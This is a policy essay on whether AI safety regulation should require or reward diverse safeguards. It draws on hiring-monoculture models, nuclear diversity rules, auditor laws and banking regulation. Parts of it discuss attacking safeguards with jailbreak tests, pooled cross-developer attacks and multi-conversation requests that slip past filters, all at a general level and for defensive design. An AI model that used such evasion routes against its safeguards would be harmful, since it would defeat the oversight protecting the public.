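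Zhou's other conclusion gives more support to a common floor. If banks already have similar businesses, rules aimed at each bank separately can be enough, because there is little variety left to remove. Leading AI developers already use much the same techniques against misuse, mostly for reasons other than compliance. A floor that required those techniques would therefore reduce variety less than the five-developer example suggests, because that example starts from complete independence. The floor could still prevent future variety, and that loss is harder to estimate.

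### When a more accurate tool gives worse results

In the banking models, similarity causes harm when something goes badly wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) found that similarity can also make ordinary decisions worse, even if the shared tool is more accurate than the tools it replaces.

They consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own employee rank the candidates, or it can buy a ranking from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Social welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

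If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices. If it wrongly ranks an excellent candidate last, neither firm corrects the error. If each firm instead has its own employees judge the candidates, the second firm may spot someone the first overlooked.

Suppose there are three candidates and only the best one is worth much. The rankings follow the standard Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. With suitable settings, an employee ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use employees, one of them hires the best candidate in 88.4% of cases. If both use the algorithm, the figure drops to 87.3%. Yet neither firm wants to go back to its own employee, because the algorithm gives it a better chance of getting the best candidate whatever the other firm does.

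Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- **A second opinion is worth having.** When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on that list.
- **A weaker competitor is better.** The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to be left.

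Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose and that leaves them worse off. The algorithm must be only moderately more accurate than the humans, because a near-perfect one would outperform two fallible employees even though both firms share it.

The Mallows model always satisfies both conditions, but other models of error don't. In one common alternative, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking has no effect, so firms should use the most accurate one. With one type of random error and 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

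The losses in their examples are also small. In one case with three candidates, total value is about 4% lower with the algorithm. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. But they allow candidates to have negative value, as when an employee costs more than their work brings in, and in some of those cases a positive total turns negative.

In a later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when each firm chooses its ranking selfishly, the outcome is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper and the one on backfiring rules.) The result holds for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings.

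The proof compares the people hired under the best arrangement with those hired under the selfish one. Under the selfish arrangement, earlier firms have already hired some of the people a firm would hire under the best one. If these people account for at least half the value of the best arrangement, the selfish arrangement already includes that half. Otherwise, more than half of the value is in people who are still available. If each firm alone switched to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement, the total value the firms could expect from these separate switches would be at least that much. Since no firm gains by switching alone, the firms' current hires must be worth at least as much in total.

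Kleinberg and colleagues call this result reassuring, and for hiring it probably is. For a regulator, a factor of two is still large, although it is a worst case and the known examples are far milder. The bound also holds only if nobody has negative value.

Neither paper is about safeguards, and the hiring model fits some parts of AI safety better than others. It applies poorly to filters, because two filters don't compete for a limited supply of good candidates. It fits the search for flaws better. When two evaluators with limited time examine an AI model, the goal is to find as many different dangerous flaws as possible between them. They could find fewer if they both use the same, more accurate test than if they use two weaker tests that cover different kinds of flaws.

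The most important assumption behind the bound here is that every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss grows as sources depart from this assumption, and that the loss has no limit without any such condition. An evaluation that consistently rated one dangerous type of flaw as harmless would break the assumption. If every evaluator relied on that evaluation, they would all leave the flaw until last, however accurate the evaluation was on everything else.

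## Rules that keep a floor and leave designs different

A regulator that wants a common floor but varied safeguards has several options. It can require different designs outright, as nuclear regulators have done for decades, or require the same proof for every design. It can let several verifiers apply their own methods, or set a single rule and allow departures from it after review. It can also leave the rules alone and watch for safeguards that fail together.

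### Forced diversity in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant has several copies of the system that shuts down the reactor, so that it can still shut down if one part breaks. The copies don't help if they all run the same faulty software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore asks anyone who wants to install a digital control system to assess what would happen if a hidden design flaw disabled every copy at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) describes how its staff should review that assessment.

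For each such failure, the applicant can show that it has prevented the failure, that the plant could withstand it, or that the added risk is small. If the risk is significant and no other measure is demonstrably adequate, the applicant must provide a backup that is unlikely to have the same flaw. The backup can be an older system already in the plant or an operator who has time to act by hand. The NRC does not require safety-grade equipment if the backup is reliable enough.

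This makes a different design easier to defend. An applicant with a diverse backup has to document why the two systems are unlikely to share a flaw. An applicant that relies on a technique other than diversity has to justify that choice in proportion to the risk. In AI, by contrast, the developer with the unusual safeguard tends to be the one who has to justify it.

Under nuclear standards, testing can replace diversity only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. That could be done for a very simple device but is impossible for a filter that processes ordinary language, so AI developers held to the same standards would need either a diverse backup or a good argument for an alternative.

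It is harder to decide how different the backup must be. The NRC's 2010 report *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, written with help from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, groups the answers into three strategies. The AI counterparts in the table are only suggestions.

| Strategy | Nuclear example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Different technologies | Sizewell, Britain: a microprocessor system with an analogue backup | An output filter, and removal of hazardous training data |
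| Different approaches within one technology | Olkiluoto 3, Finland: ordinary processors, backed up by programmable logic chips | A classifier that reads text, and one that reads activations |
| Different architectures within one approach | Two makes of microprocessor | Two text classifiers built on different base models |

The NRC commissioned this work because its earlier guidance listed six kinds of diversity, including different designs, equipment, software and people, but didn't explain which combinations were enough. Plant operators typically concluded that using different people carried the least regulatory uncertainty. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this is a weak form of diversity on its own, because programs written by separate programmers often failed on the same inputs. A vague requirement for diversity can therefore push everyone towards whichever kind is easiest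 to get approved.

The report also includes a method for scoring a system's diversity, but the NRC now warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it shouldn't be the only evidence. A regulator that tried to score the diversity of AI filters today would have even less evidence to rely on.

The main cost of requiring diversity is extra equipment, engineering and maintenance. Writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, Campbell (2022) argued in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* that required diversity had become a barrier to replacing obsolete systems with more reliable ones. One utility reported that digital upgrades to three kinds of control system had cut the emergency shutdowns linked to them by 74% to 95%. Those weren't safety systems, and the institute's members would save money under a looser rule, but a diversity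 requirement can still do harm if it keeps a worse system in service for longer.

Campbell's strongest objection is that if engineers design the main system and its backup to meet the same mistaken requirement, both will contain the mistake and both will pass their tests. He also cites aviation experts who blame the complexity of diverse systems for errors that led to aircraft accidents.

The NRC accepted part of this criticism. In August 2022 its executive director for operations asked the commissioners to allow risk-based approaches, including designs with no automatic diverse backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). They agreed, with edits, in May 2023. The wider overhaul of reactor licensing that the NRC proposed in July 2026 goes in the same direction. Its 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count, include more risk-based alternatives to prescriptive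 requirements. So the best-known example of forced diversity has become less strict, though the basic idea remains. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reported that regulators in different countries all saw a need for diversity but accepted various ways to show that a plant was protected.

The nuclear rules concern layers within a single plant, so every plant could have the same main system and the same backup and still comply. An AI version would stop one jailbreak from defeating all of a developer's safeguards, but it wouldn't make those safeguards different from a competitor's.

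The NRC also defines independence strictly when an applicant relies on diversity within the system. The diverse parts must not share power supplies or memory whose failure could disable the safety function, and they must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both. Two AI classifiers could easily break an equivalent rule, for instance if the same language model had labelled both developers' training examples.

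*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes diversity as "a protection against uncertainty", which engineers use more as the uncertainty or the stakes increase. That is a reason to reserve forced diversity for the most dangerous capabilities. The NRC similarly requires a detailed assessment for the systems most important to safety and can waive it for the least important.

### The same proof from every design

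A gentler approach is to specify a result and ask every developer for the same evidence of achieving it, whether its safeguard is conventional or not. Developers with unconventional safeguards then have no extra burden of justification.

Most regulators don't go this far. The NRC's review plan is technically voluntary, but applicants have to identify every difference between their design and the plan's criteria and explain why the alternative is acceptable. When the NRC's staff proposed the risk-based route, they kept the old one. Under the NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs*, any approach that was acceptable before would stay acceptable. This is fair to companies that relied on the old rules, but familiar designs keep their advantage.

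Britain's rules for offshore oil come closer. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every installation. The operator has to identify the major hazards and show that it controls the risks, even if its platform is a standard design.

The obvious cost is more proof, and it matters who pays for it. Developer E, from the earlier example, had a different filter worth €6 million in total but only €1 million to E itself, and justifying it cost €2 million. E's choice depends on how much more it must spend on proof than it would with the common filter. If the regulator demanded €1.5 million of proof for the common filter as well, E's extra cost would fall to €500,000 and it would switch to the different filter. But four competitors that kept the common filter would then spend €6 million on proof between them, which is more than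 the €4 million net gain from E's switch.

The regulator could instead pay for a public test that works on any design. If this cut E's cost of proof to €500,000, E would switch and nobody else would pay more. The net gain would be €5.5 million minus the cost of the test. In this example, lowering E's burden is therefore better than raising everyone else's, unless the extra scrutiny also finds flaws in the common filter. That could well happen, since most people's safety depends on that filter.

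The best objection is that equal rules don't guarantee equal treatment. The EU Code's reporting rules are already fairly even-handed, yet a conventional filter is still easier to defend because it is familiar. No record shows which design prevents the rarest disasters, so officials have to judge the arguments for each design instead of its results, and they may well find the familiar argument easier to believe.

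### Several approved verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed another approach in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, each with its own rules. AI developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

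Legal services in England and Wales are a partial example. A public board oversees several approved regulators, but for most lawyers the regulator depends on which branch of the profession they join. Credit ratings are a less encouraging precedent. American financial rules relied on ratings from approved agencies, and issuers chose and paid the agency that rated their securities. Before the 2008 crisis, the three largest agencies all gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, so having three verifiers did not prevent leniency or a shared error.

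California has now passed a much milder version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes it as a voluntary and flexible framework. According to the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. It can charge the developer it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

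Unlike Hadfield and Clark's idea, the law sets no outcome for the verifiers to achieve and doesn't require developers to hire one. An earlier version might have given developers a strong reason to do so, because certification could have protected them in lawsuits, according to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This avoids rewarding developers who find a lenient verifier, but it may leave the verifiers with few customers.

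SB 813 also allows variety in one respect and discourages it in another. Verifiers can bring their own methods, but the agency must, as far as practicable, align its criteria with existing audit standards "to promote consistency, comparability, and reliability". A verifier with an unusual test might therefore find it harder to get designated, and the burden of justification would then fall on the verifier instead of the developer.

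Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors can't take a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a compromising interest. These rules make each auditor independent of its client, but they don't make two clients' audits independent of each other, as the Irregular case showed.

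Business groups objected to an earlier version of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, told legislators that a registry without clear standards would promote "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". Her concern is reasonable, but the natural remedy, a common audit standard, would make the audits more alike.

MLex (2026) expects the two laws to be a first step towards further audit requirements, and Illinois lawmakers have also considered audits in SB 315. If audits become compulsory before many organisations can do them, most developers could end up using the same few auditors. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of missing a certain kind of flaw, independently of the others.

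| Auditors in the market | At least one overlooks the flaw | All overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Three | 27% | 0.1% |

With one auditor, either every developer is warned or none is. With three, it is much more likely that at least one developer's flaw goes unnoticed, but much less likely that every developer's does. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm, as it did for the safeguards themselves. The figures assume that the three auditors use different tests. If they all license the same benchmark, the second row will look much like the first.

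Having only a few auditors would therefore bring back some sameness, mostly in what developers know about their weaknesses and less in how they build their safeguards. Requiring developers to change auditors regularly would help. EU law already makes listed companies change their financial auditor, normally after ten years at most. A shorter limit for AI would give each developer a second view of its safeguards without requiring more auditors.

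### Departures under review

The Basel accords set common capital rules for banks around the world. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued that these rules had encouraged banks everywhere to follow similar and mistaken strategies before the financial crisis. For example, the accords required less capital for mortgages than for ordinary business loans, so banks in many countries had the same reason to hold more mortgages. Romano asked how to make a single harmonised rulebook like this less dangerous.

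Romano would keep the Basel rules as the default but let a country depart from them. Other regulators would review the proposed departure, monitor its effects, and disallow it if it turned out to increase the risk to the global financial system. This would reduce the chance that every bank makes the same mistake and generate evidence about which rules work best.

Nobody has adopted the proposal for Basel. The Basel Committee's existing reviews do nearly the opposite, grading countries on how closely their rules match the accords. In 2014 the Committee rated the EU "materially non-compliant". The EU's departures mostly loosened the rules, so the grade may have been deserved, but under this kind of grading, a different rule counts as a defect by default.

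For AI, the closest existing provision is the EU Code's clause that lets developers replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. Romano's reviewers would instead ask whether the departure makes the whole system riskier. A filter that lets through slightly more attacks than the common one, but different attacks, could fail a test like the Code's and pass Romano's.

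This is an advantage when the danger is that everyone fails together, but a serious drawback for biological weapons, where one failure is enough to cause the harm. A regulator that adopted Romano's test would have to limit it to harms that grow with the number of failures.

Reviewers also need time and expertise, and they would have to monitor a departure for years. The best objection is that monitoring works poorly for rare disasters. A bad safeguard might look fine until somebody seriously attacks it, just as a bad bank rule might look fine until the next crisis. Attack tests can supply some of the missing evidence, so the problem is probably less severe for jailbreaks than for banking crises.

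### One supervisor for all developers

Somebody has to examine all developers' safeguards to find out how alike they are, because none of these arrangements shows this by itself. Zhou's banking regulator had to look across the whole sector for the same reason.

The EU's AI Office is in the best position to do this, since developers already report their safeguards to it. It would also need a register of who supplied each filter, which model labelled the filter's training data, whose hardware protects the weights and which evaluator tested each safeguard. It would then need to measure how often different developers' safeguards fail together. Testers could pool successful attacks from every developer and try each one on all the others. With 500 attacks and five developers, this takes 2,000 runs (four for each attack), which requires little effort if the testers can automate it.

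European financial supervisors already keep something like the register. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must record their contracts with technology suppliers. The supervisors use the records to identify suppliers that much of the sector depends on, and they oversee those suppliers directly.

An AI register that listed each developer's evaluators might have shortened the Irregular affair, which took weeks to come out. A supervisor could have used the list to contact all of Irregular's clients the day it heard from Anthropic.

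The drawbacks are mostly about secrecy. A collection of attacks that work on every leading model would be very valuable to a criminal or a hostile government, and its theft would itself be a common-cause failure. The supervisor could reduce the danger by leaving the attacks with the testers and keeping only the results. Developers would also worry about trade secrets, and those outside the supervisor's jurisdiction wouldn't report at all.

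The best objection is that knowing about a monoculture doesn't end it. If the supervisor discovers that four of five developers use the same vendor's filter, it can warn them, but it still needs a rule that gives one of them a reason to change. A supervisor that sees everyone's safeguards could even make the monoculture worse, if officials who have approved four similar filters start to treat the fifth developer's filter as abnormal.

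### Three objections to variety

People who prefer a common design can object that separately built safeguards may share errors anyway, that variety makes audits harder, and that a developer may defend a weak safeguard by calling it different. Some of the five approaches answer these objections better than others.

| Approach | Shared errors remain | Audits become harder | Weak design passes as different |
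|---|---|---|---|
| Forced diversity | Partly solved; a shared requirement can still mislead both designs | Yes, with more layers to check | Unlikely, since the backup comes on top of the main safeguard |
| Same proof from every design | Not solved; two filters with the same flaw can both pass | Yes, unless one test suits all designs | Unlikely, if the test is good |
| Several verifiers | Solved only if their tests differ | Less work for the state, but results are hard to compare | Likely, if developers can shop for leniency |
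| Reviewed departures | Reviewers can ask about them | Only for departures | Possible, if reviewers are generous |
| One supervisor | Measured but not solved | Little change | Not affected, since supervision approves no designs |

The objection about shared errors is the hardest to answer with a rule about design, because engineers can't know in advance which mistakes they have in common, so those errors have to be measured. The worry about weak designs is easier to answer, because a regulator can refuse to give credit for difference until a safeguard has met the floor. Requiring the same standard of proof from every safeguard and measuring how often they fail together could therefore address most of both concerns.

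### Rewriting a filter requirement

Suppose a standard contains this clause: "Developers shall screen answers with a classifier that blocks at least 95% of the dangerous requests in the reference test. A developer may use another measure if it demonstrates equivalent protection." The clause sets a floor, but it also specifies a design and puts an extra burden on developers who choose a different one. A regulator could replace it with three rules.

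1. With all safeguards running, at most 5% of the dangerous requests in an attack test may get a harmful answer, whatever method the developer uses.
2. Every developer takes the same test and files the same evidence. The testers may adapt their attacks to the design in front of them.
3. The testers also try the requests that got past the most widely used safeguard. If fewer than a quarter of them work, and the developer has met the floor, the regulator refunds its testing costs up to €2 million.

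Three developers take a test of 10,000 dangerous requests. The most widely used filter lets through 400 of them.

| Developer | Method | Requests that get through | Of the 400 that beat the common filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Its own version of the common filter | 400 | 240 (60%) | Passes, no refund |
| G | Hazardous data removed from training, plus account checks | 450 | 30 (7.5%) | Passes, with refund |
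| H | An experimental method | 900 | 10 (2.5%) | Fails |

H's safeguard differs most from the common filter, but it gets no credit for that because it lets through 9% of requests. G's is slightly weaker than the common filter. Under the old clause, an official could have rejected it as less than equivalent, even though it blocks 95.5% of requests and the clause required only 95%. Under the new rules it passes, and only 30 requests get past both G and the common filter, compared with 240 that get past both F and the common filter.

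The third rule uses the share of attacks that carry over, not the coincident-failure ratio, because a poor filter can score well on the ratio. A filter that let through half of all requests at random would have a ratio of 1, which indicates independent failures, but half the attacks that work against the common filter would also work against it.

The reward is money because lighter supervision, the more obvious reward, would mean fewer checks on the least familiar designs. In the example of developer E, a €2 million refund would cover the whole cost of proof. E would come out €1 million ahead, the regulator would pay the €2 million, and the total gain would still be €4 million. For harms that a single failure can cause, the refund should be smaller or absent, and the regulator would do better to spend the money on a stricter floor.

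If G's method succeeds, others will copy it. Once most developers use it, the testers will measure other safeguards against it, and the refund will go to whoever builds something different. The regulator would have to keep the same comparison for a few years at a time, or developers would be afraid to invest in a design that might lose its refund as soon as it was ready.

The test is the weakest part of the new clause. If it leaves out requests spread over several innocent-looking conversations, F, G and the common filter could all be open to that attack, and the table would still show G as safely different. The regulator could set aside part of each test for attackers who work without a list, and every few years change the team that runs it.
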